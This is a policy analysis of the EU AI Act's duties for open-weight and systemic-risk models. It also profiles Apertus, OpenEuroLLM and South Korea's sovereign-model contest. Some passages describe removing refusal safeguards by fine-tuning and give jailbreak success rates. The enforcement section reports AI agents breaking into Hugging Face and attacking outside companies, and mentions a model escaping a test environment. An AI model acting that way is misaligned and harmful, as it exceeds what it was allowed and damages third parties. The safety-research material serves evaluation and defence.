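The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk from capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure these capabilities in advance, so the law uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission must update this threshold when technical progress makes it out of date, but had not done so in the text of July 2026.

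The count of training compute is cumulative. Under Recital 111, it includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. The two weeks usually start before the provider crosses the threshold, because developers reserve the chips for a large run months ahead. A public developer may know on the day it receives its allocation of supercomputer time.

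When it notifies the Commission, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing under Article 52 of the Act that its model "exceptionally" carries no systemic risk, for example because it is well short of the most advanced models. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A developer that delays its safety work in the hope of winning may therefore have been in breach for months by the time it is refused.

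The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or its impact match those of the most advanced models. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

Once a model is in this class, its provider has four further duties under Article 55, as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces it. The provider must:

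- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The provider of a systemic-risk model also loses the open-source exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says that open-source providers of these models are "not exempt from any of their obligations".

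| Duty | Open release, no systemic risk | Open release, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU developers) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, security | No | Yes |

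### Reducing risk when nobody can recall the copies

Article 55 is much easier to comply with for a company that runs its model on its own servers. If users get a closed model to help with a cyberattack, the company can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model the same day. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to copies already downloaded. It can take down the download page, warn users and publish a corrected version, but people who want the faulty version will keep it.

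Incidents are also harder to report, because the developer has no logs of what others do with the model on their own machines. It has to rely on press reports, researchers and the companies that use its model. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen with an open-weight model.

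So nearly all the risk reduction has to happen before release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expects signatories to take the release method into account and to choose safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure, including attempts to fine-tune them away. It suggests measures such as staged access, in which the developer first lets a small group use the model and holds back the weights until it knows more. This is probably the most useful idea in the Code for an open-weight developer, because mistakes can still be reversed during that period.

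The security commitment requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish them, after which theft is no longer a concern. A model that is weaker than at least one model already available for download is exempt from the commitment.

The main question is whether safeguards survive modification, and the evidence is mostly discouraging. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests at the end of training, so fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

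Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on hazardous biology out of the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. These models withstood sustained attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for far longer than models with later safeguards. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and nobody knows how well the method would work on a model fifty times larger. Filtering also does less to reduce cyber risk, because finding and fixing a software flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting one.

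The other option is to assume that the safeguards will fail. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's best closed model at the time and fell below the company's threshold for high risk. This is a better test for open weights than checking whether the model refuses bad requests, since it measures what the model could do after an attacker removed the refusals. But it may underestimate the risk if the testers' attack is weak, and techniques for getting more out of a published model keep improving after its release.

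The argument that a release adds little to what attackers can already download is fair for a model weaker than Kimi K3, and the Code's security exemption rests on similar reasoning. But the argument lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else, because if one company publishes a dangerous model without adequate testing, every later developer can cite that model to justify its own release.

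### A test before release, or a deterrent?

Some lawyers read Article 55 as requiring developers to test models before release. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) says that providers must evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, using internal or external testers. This is based on Recital 114 of the Act. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release. CSET considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

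The provider runs or commissions the tests itself, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and releases the model without waiting for permission. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exceptions. A provider can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exception requires detailed knowledge of the other model, which a developer normally has only for its own models and perhaps for open-weight ones. Open weights could therefore make compliance easier for later developers.

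It is less clear whether the Commission can intervene before a developer uploads the weights. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, yet Article 52 can require a notification during training. A Commission official told reporters in October 2026 that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The outlet expects legal disputes over this interpretation. The question matters more for open weights than for closed models, because the AI Office can intervene the day after a closed model launches, but that is too late for open weights.

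The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, once notified of a model, to start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before formally requesting access to the model. The provider does not have to delay the release in the meantime. However, a company that ignored serious concerns from its regulator and released the model would find it very hard to argue later that any infringement was accidental.

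Critics argue that these duties discourage companies from publishing weights in Europe. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta had already excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for Llama 4. The argument has some force, because a developer that releases weights accepts a risk it cannot correct later, and a cautious company may well prefer to sell access instead. Small developers have another reason to hesitate, because expert evaluators for biological or cyber risks are scarce and expensive.

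The evidence for this view is thin, however. A company can refuse to sign a voluntary code and still release weights, and companies' complaints about EU data protection law explain Llama 4's licence just as plausibly. Mistral and Domyn, which both publish weights, signed the whole Code. The most demanding duties also apply only above 10²⁵ FLOP, which most publicly funded models will never reach. A developer should probably hesitate to release the weights of a model that does reach it and could help attackers once its safeguards are removed.

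### Responsibility after someone modifies the model

Under the Commission's test, someone who modifies an open-weight model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose that EUROPA's training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. The modifier's threshold is then

1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 2.2 million hours on H100 chips at half their peak speed. Each token takes the same amount of arithmetic as before, so the modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens. A justice ministry that fine-tuned EUROPA on 10 billion tokens of court rulings would use one five-hundredth of that and would owe nothing as a model provider. A modifier that does cross the line has to document only its own changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

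Many developers never disclose how much compute they used to train a model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the threshold at which a modifier of such a model becomes a provider is then based on a fixed figure instead of a third of the model's actual training compute. The threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) if the original model carries systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) if it doesn't. If a model without systemic risk took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a modifier that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10²³ before becoming a provider. A modifier that didn't know would become one at a tenth of that, after about 19,000 H100-hours, or three days on 256 chips. National projects that build on foreign weights therefore have a practical reason to prefer developers that publish their training compute.

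The one-third rule suits ministries and start-ups, which could not sensibly write documentation for a model that someone else trained, but it works badly for safety. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so a person who does this and republishes the model will almost never become a provider under the guidelines. Criminal law and other rules may still apply to that person, as may the Act's rules on systems if the modified model goes into a product. The Act's systemic-risk duties stay with the original developer, which must assess risks from the model's use even though it has no control over the modified copy.

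The Commission states that these guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could decide that a small modification with a large effect on risk makes the modifier responsible. Until one does, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own interpretation.

### Public money and research

Public funding does not reduce a developer's duties under the Act, because the definition of a provider covers public authorities as well as companies, and a grant does not legally make a model a research project.

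Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide, says research models may be fully exempt. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) is more cautious, arguing that the Act often does not account for how AI researchers really work. Academics routinely publish their models so that others can check and reuse them, which also lets companies use them.

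If a public laboratory releases its model under a research-only licence, it supports its claim that research is the model's sole purpose but forfeits the open-source exemption. An unrestricted licence secures that exemption but undermines the research claim. A laboratory that wants its work used widely should probably choose the unrestricted licence and accept the duties to write a copyright policy and a summary. A university can manage both duties if it keeps records of its data from the start.

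EUROPA could not rely on the research exclusion in any case. The Commission wants companies and governments to use it.

### EUROPA on both sides of the threshold

EUROPA's design will largely decide on which side of 10²⁵ FLOP it finishes. At 15 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the threshold when about 110 billion of its weights are active at a time:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹

That would be more than a fifth of EUROPA's planned 500 billion parameters. Developers of mixture-of-experts models usually activate a much smaller share. With 40 billion active parameters, the main run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving ample room for fine-tuning and synthetic data before the total reaches 10²⁵. EUROPA is therefore more likely to finish below the threshold than above it, unless Domyn trains for much longer or adds computing from its own Colosseum cluster.

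If EUROPA stays below the systemic-risk threshold, Domyn must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the open-source exemption covers the other duties if the licence qualifies. The summary could be politically interesting because it should show which governments handed over court records or broadcasting archives. The Commission could still designate EUROPA as a systemic-risk model. A model that 27 governments adopted might have a large impact on the EU market even if its abilities are middling, but a designation at launch seems unlikely.

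If EUROPA crosses the threshold, Domyn must notify the Commission, probably before training ends. By the planned launch in June 2027, it must also evaluate the model, arrange for outside testers, write its risk report and set up an incident process. These tasks would add a lot of work to a schedule that already looks tight. Domyn would also have to write the full documentation, even if it releases the model under an open licence.

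Domyn's easiest option would be to rebut the presumption. EUROPA will have used a small fraction of the computing behind the leading models, so Domyn would have good grounds to argue that the model's capabilities don't match theirs. But Domyn won the prize with a promise to build a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. It could reply that outperforming them on tasks such as translating Latvian does not create a systemic risk, and that would probably be enough. The Commission would be judging a model that it chose, funded with computing time and wants to succeed, so an outside opinion from the Act's scientific panel would make a decision in Domyn's favour more credible.

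Published weights are no easier to recall when a model falls just below the threshold. A 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with published weights poses almost the same risk as one at 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the developer has a legal duty to test only the second. EuroHPC or the Commission could close this gap in the funding contract by requiring an evaluation of a deliberately modified version of the model before Domyn publishes any weights, whatever the final compute total. The published conditions require only compliance with the Act.

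### The Commission's powers and their use so far

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's main powers over model providers have been to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that the AI Office can order a provider to take a model off the market. For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described these as powers to evaluate models before release, but whether they extend that far depends on the dispute about testing.

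The AI Office has little need to request access to an open-weight model to evaluate it, since it can download the model like anyone else. It would still need the provider's cooperation to see the training data, the code or the results of internal tests. An order to withdraw the model would be far less effective, because it could stop the provider from distributing the model but would not remove existing copies.

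Fines for general-purpose model providers go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The limit is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a university with almost no commercial income. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It must hear the provider first and keep the fine proportionate, and it takes commitments under the Code into account. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

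Staff are the more immediate constraint. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. That is a small team for a market that includes every significant model in the world. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The AI Office has since opened a public complaints tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. The Omnibus has also added to its workload. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now supervises both the model and the product built on it when one company makes both. This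 would apply to Domyn if it sold an assistant based on EUROPA.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. His firm acts as EU representative for model providers, and he found the office much more cooperative before August than afterwards.

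In October the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI further requests for information about incidents in which their agents, models that act on their own over many steps, attacked outside companies and websites. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Such requests come well before any finding of infringement, and the Commission has announced no fine, though Punto Informatico called this an investigation. The models ran on the companies' own systems, so the AI Office has not yet shown publicly how it would handle an incident involving weights that anyone can download.

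## Apertus and OpenEuroLLM: public institutions as developers

The EUROPA contest gave public computing time to a company, but a government can instead have its universities and supercomputing centres build the model. Switzerland did this with Apertus. Its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and launched it on 2 September 2025, according to Allen's *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (2025). The closest EU equivalent is OpenEuroLLM, in which universities, research institutes and a few companies share an EU grant. It released its first official model in December 2026. Both projects set out to publish fully open models, and the Swiss team measured part of what that costs.

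### How the Swiss team trained Apertus

The project's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both use all their weights for every token. Each was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English.

The larger model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the usual formula gives. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips. The run used up to 4,096 of them at once, more than a third of the machine. The team thinks it could now repeat the run in about 90 days, using 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the chips.

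Apertus is at about two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so its developers have only the light duties that the EU applies to open releases.

CSCS supported the work with a grant of computing time on Alps, so the model's cost is hard to estimate. Renting the 6 million chip-hours at, say, two dollars each would have cost a company $12 million, not counting failed runs, experiments and salaries. The report lists about a hundred contributors, nearly all from universities and CSCS, along with two lawyers from the firm Vischer. The universities released the models, the code and their other results under permissive licences that allow commercial use.

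### Compliance in the training data

The AI Act requires developers to respect copyright opt-outs but leaves them to work out how. Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated crawlers may copy. Developers who check this file at all normally do so only when they collect a page. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2019 would still be in the older collections that most models train on.

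The Swiss team applied the opt-outs backwards in time:

1. It ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to two large public collections, and took the top million English and top million non-English domains.
2. It fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and checked whether it blocked AI crawlers.
3. It removed the blocked content from everything collected between 2013 and 2024.

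Excluding sites that block crawlers removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the rest from Apertus's training data. The loss in quality may be larger than the loss in volume, because professional publishers have the most reason to block crawlers. The method also has gaps, because the team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, and blocking a newspaper's own site doesn't remove copies of its articles from other sites.

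The filter for personal data is much weaker. Software used pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with neutral markers. It didn't look for names or home addresses, and the team left mathematics and code unfiltered because the patterns produced too many false matches there. A separate filter removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

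To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team changed the training objective itself. A model normally learns by trying to predict every token in a text. Apertus used a variant called Goldfish loss, which skips some of them:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and P is the probability the model gave it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts towards training and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. About one token in 50 doesn't count. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which one, so an identical passage has the same tokens excluded each time it appears. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to go wrong at them when reciting the passage.

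The skipped tokens made up about 0.3 trillion of the run's 15 trillion, or 2 per cent. To test whether the model would reproduce its training text, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times, and then prompted the model with the opening lines of those passages. Its continuations overlapped with the originals no more than they did for books that were not in the training data.

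The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 test passages, all from very famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these texts on the web have different line breaks, which shift the gaps, so the model could learn from one copy the words hidden in another. This is a serious weakness for copyright, since popular songs and widely shared news articles also exist in many slightly different copies.

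### The cost of clean fine-tuning data

After the main training run, developers fine-tune a model on example questions and answers so that it follows instructions. Many good collections have licences that are unclear or rule out commercial use. The Swiss team kept only those that anyone may redistribute and use commercially.

It measured the effect by fine-tuning an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model on Tulu 3, a data collection from Ai2, with and without the licence filter. The filter lowered the average of 13 benchmark scores by about 6 per cent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell by half under strict marking, from 51 to 25 per cent, and by about a quarter under more lenient marking. Average scores on multilingual tests fell by 4 per cent, and a few scores rose slightly. Of the compliance measures, this one has the clearest measured reduction in performance,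 although it affected a tiny part of the data by volume.

Finally, the team documented its work by publishing the data-preparation scripts, training code, intermediate versions of the model and logs. For the main training text, it released the code that recreates the dataset, so it does not have to redistribute other people's articles. The published record includes failures, which other public laboratories can now avoid repeating. For example, the engineers switched to a less precise number format that ran 26 per cent faster, but had to switch back when the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens.

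### Results at release

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with the open models of 2025. These are the scores of the fine-tuned versions, in per cent.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
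| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus performed well below Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, open-weight models of the same size. But Ai2's OLMo 2, which is also fully open, beat Apertus in English and mathematics with less than half as many parameters, so full openness can't explain the whole gap. The Swiss team had devoted much of its training text to languages other than English and had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and code. It also suspected that it had set the larger model's learning rate too low, but the schedule was too tight to run more experiments.

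The choice of languages did help. Apertus scored highest of the fully open models on the INCLUDE benchmark, and it translated between German and all six written varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did. Romansh is a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers.

The team did not try to make Apertus resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It reasoned that anyone holding the weights can train the safeguards away, and left this protection to whoever offers the model to the public. In HarmBench, a standard test, about 32 per cent of attempts to get harmful output from the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded, compared with 39 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 11 per cent for Qwen2.5. A company that offers Apertus to customers therefore needs its own filters.

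### Foreign components

The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch but used foreign components. The chips and the base of the training code come from Nvidia, and the team adapted the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from a Mistral model.

The team also used foreign models in the last stage of fine-tuning. Versions of Llama and Qwen generated sample answers for Apertus to learn from. On controversial questions, the team wanted Apertus to follow the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that it had tested in a survey of Swiss residents. On average, 97 per cent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The team used Qwen3, a Chinese model developed by Alibaba, to score answers against the charter. Apertus doesn't continue to depend on Alibaba, which can't withdraw anything from the finished model, but any bias in Qwen3's scoring could have carried over.

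### Apertus since its release

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called Apertus "unusable". A year later it had passed four million downloads, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. Downloads are a poor measure of use, so the deployment count is more informative. Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translation jobs involving Switzerland's national languages or sensitive documents.

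The Swiss universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It accepts images and audio and connects better to outside tools, according to IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, claims it is competitive with the best open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, a comparison that leaves out much larger open-weight models such as Kimi K3. Swissinfo found that version 1.5 was closing the gap with its rivals but was still weak on key tasks. Lavrovsky responds that Apertus was never meant to compete with ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt.

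The project's claim about legal compliance has also become more modest. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative's older website described Apertus as built to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. By November its main site said only that the developers use techniques to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorisation. The newer wording is easier to defend because the filters have gaps.

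### OpenEuroLLM: a grant shared by many institutions

In an EU grant consortium, the partners write one proposal, divide the work and sign an agreement listing what they will deliver. A coordinator handles the reporting, and each partner employs its own staff. OpenEuroLLM is partly funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts the budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, or roughly €35 million, most of it from grants. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads the project.

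OpenEuroLLM lists a dozen universities and research organisations as partners, including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Germany's Jülich research centre and Fraunhofer IAIS, which is also part of EUROPA. The participating companies, none of which owns the project, include LightOn of France; Aleph Alpha, which now belongs to Canada's Cohere; and Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chipmaker AMD.

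The consortium announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). It has about 9 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the partners trained it on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages, using 1,024 of Leonardo's chips. English, mathematics and code make up 80 per cent of the text, which leaves 20 per cent for other languages, half their share in Apertus. The design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3.

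By the usual formula for training compute, the run took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a twelfth of the figure for Apertus 70B. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours on Leonardo's older Nvidia chips at 35 per cent utilisation, or eight weeks on 1,024 chips. Each winner of the Commission's 2024 contest received more chip-hours than that.

OpenEuroLLM published Prelude's weights, code, logs, test results and most of its training data under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had yet to release the data for the final training phase or a version that follows instructions. Prelude only continues text and has no safety training, and the developers warn against using it as a chatbot. They report that in their own tests on multilingual benchmarks, it ranks among the strongest of the open models compared.

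One objection is that the consortium spreads its effort too thin. Its website lists seven goals, and only the first is to develop strong models. The others include benchmarks, datasets, shared tools and building a community. By late 2026 the partners had also run a winter school and sponsored a conference. A smaller group of institutions, working around a single supercomputer, had released a model nearly eight times larger 15 months earlier.

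Supporters of the consortium can reply that Europe's effort was already scattered. Fraunhofer had trained Teuken, Barcelona the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra, and Silo AI and the University of Turku the 34-billion-parameter Poro. In the Swiss team's tests on INCLUDE, Teuken scored 40 per cent and Salamandra 42, against 54 for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. OpenEuroLLM brings these teams into one project, and its datasets and tests in small languages will be useful even if other developers build better models. This is a good defence of the consortium as research infrastructure. But it looks like a slow way to produce a leading model, and a modest first model after spending on this scale suggests that a shortage of chips was not the main problem.

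### Why neither is at the frontier

More money would help both projects, but the Swiss one is also close to the limits of its machine. Suppose that CSCS gave all 10,752 chips of Alps to one model for a full year, at the efficiency of the Apertus run:

6.7 × 10²⁴ × (10,752 ÷ 4,096) × (365 ÷ 90) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is still about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and climate scientists and physicists would have to do without the computer for a year. A company can buy more chips with the revenue from selling access to its models, but a university has to apply for another grant.

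The models also stayed small because the Swiss team decided against a mixture of experts, which it judged too risky for the first release. Public developers also have few users to learn from. The email company Proton now offers Apertus in its assistant and passes on anonymised chats from users who agree, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Large companies have had this kind of feedback for years.

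Full openness also limits a developer's training data, a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. A company can license a newspaper archive, train on it and keep it private. A fully open developer can't publish such an archive, so it has to do without the text or give up part of its openness. But openness makes later models cheaper to develop. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude partly on datasets that Ai2 and Nvidia had published, and any public laboratory can start from the Swiss filters.

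Apertus 2.0 is in training on thousands of Alps chips and is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says it will be the largest model the Swiss can train on their own infrastructure. At the efficiency of the first run, a run on 4,096 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half months. The Swiss universities would then have to meet the AI Act's systemic-risk duties.

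## South Korea: a contest with eliminations

South Korea paid several teams to build large models at the same time and planned to drop the weakest every six months until two were left. Its Ministry of Science and ICT has judged finished models, twice so far, whereas the Commission judged EUROPA on a proposal. The ministry expelled one of the favourites for reusing Chinese weights, and in August 2026 it eliminated the team with the best score on an international benchmark.

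### The call and the five teams

The ministry began taking applications on 20 June 2025. The goal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models from the previous six months. The target rises as those models improve, so a team could meet it in one round and miss it in the next even if its own model was no worse.

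Fifteen teams applied and ten passed the document review (Choi, 2025, *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*). On 4 August the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's main internet portal), SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI (owned by a games company). Unsuccessful applicants included Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies, a small start-up.

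The five were to share 200 billion won (about $140 million) of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Most of it came in kind. Only LG, Upstage and NC AI received the first allowance of chips. Each got either 512 of Nvidia's B200s or 1,024 of the older H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. The ministry was already renting chips for the project from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, so two of the contestants were paid to supply their rivals.

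The ministry also bought training data for all the teams, setting aside 10 billion won for shared purchases, including material from the National Archives and the patent office, and 20 billion for broadcast video. Each team got another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Domyn, by contrast, had to ask European heads of state for data after it had won. Korean teams that recruited researchers from abroad could claim matching funds of up to 2 billion won a year until 2027, even if they had been eliminated. Only Upstage asked for them.

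The ministry gave credit to proposals that let other companies use the models commercially, but it didn't impose a single licence. The state's share of the costs depended partly on how openly a team released its work, so a team could choose to be less open and pay more itself.

### The first evaluation

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user feedback for 25. LG AI Research came first with 90.2, against an average of 79.7, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The ministry did not publish the other scores, to avoid harming the companies.

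The ministry had agreed the tests with the contestants, including some benchmarks specific to each team. When reporters asked how close the models were to foreign ones, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, replied that some had matched or beaten the target models that each company had set (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). That is a much easier standard than 95 per cent of frontier performance, and Ryu acknowledged that the models still trailed the best ones.

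The plan was to drop one team, and NC AI had the lowest score. The ministry dropped NC AI but also removed Naver Cloud, which was among the top four, because the company had not trained all of its model itself.

### What "from scratch" means

Naver's model could handle images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, which turn a picture or a recording into numbers that the language model can process. Naver took the weights of its image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen and kept them frozen, or unchanged, while it trained the rest of the model. The ministry found that Naver had done the same with an existing open model for audio.

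The evidence was a comparison of weights. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, gives a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent between Naver's encoder and Alibaba's. This measure treats each set of weights as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates

cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other. Two large sets of weights trained from different random starting values usually score near 0, so 0.9951 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The measure is less reliable for some small components, such as the scaling factors between layers. These tend to be positive and of similar size in every model, so two unrelated models can score highly. Naver admitted using the encoder, which settled the question in this case.

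The call for applications had defined an independent model as one that a Korean team designs and pre-trains itself, that is not fine-tuned from a foreign model, and that raises no licensing issues with other companies' models, according to Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은*. Officials later added that a team using open-source components must reset the weights and retrain on data it obtained itself. These are four separate tests, and the same model can pass some and fail others.

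The deciding test was whether teams had trained their models from random initial weights. Naver had not done so for its encoders. The ministry checked the technical reports of the other four teams and found that they had all designed and trained their models themselves.

A team's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections whose numerical values are set in training, is much harder to judge. Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, said in ZDNet Korea's *외부 칩·OS 쓴 삼성폰도 독자 제품…AI 독자성, '기여도'에 달렸다* (2026) that nobody would accept an exact copy of Llama 3's design as a Korean model, even if a Korean company retrained it from scratch. He also argued that a product can include borrowed parts and still count as a company's own, as Samsung's phones do although they run Google's Android. His company was about to compete for a place in the project, so he had an interest in a flexible definition,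 but his point about Llama is sound.

A strict architecture test would have caused trouble for more than one team. According to 박 (2026), *1차 평가 네이버 탈락 '이변'…2차선 '독자성' 더 따진다*, evaluators criticised Upstage for not naming open-source work it had drawn on, and made a similar complaint about SK Telecom. The ministry treated this as a lapse in professional ethics and let the experts reflect it in their scores. That seems reasonable, because nearly every current language model, including OpenEuroLLM's Prelude, borrows from published designs.

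No team could pass a test of using only its own data, because the ministry bought shared datasets for all of them and NVIDIA announced that the project would use its software and its open Nemotron datasets. The officials' phrase "data it had obtained itself" must therefore mean lawfully acquired data that the team chose and processed, which is a weak condition.

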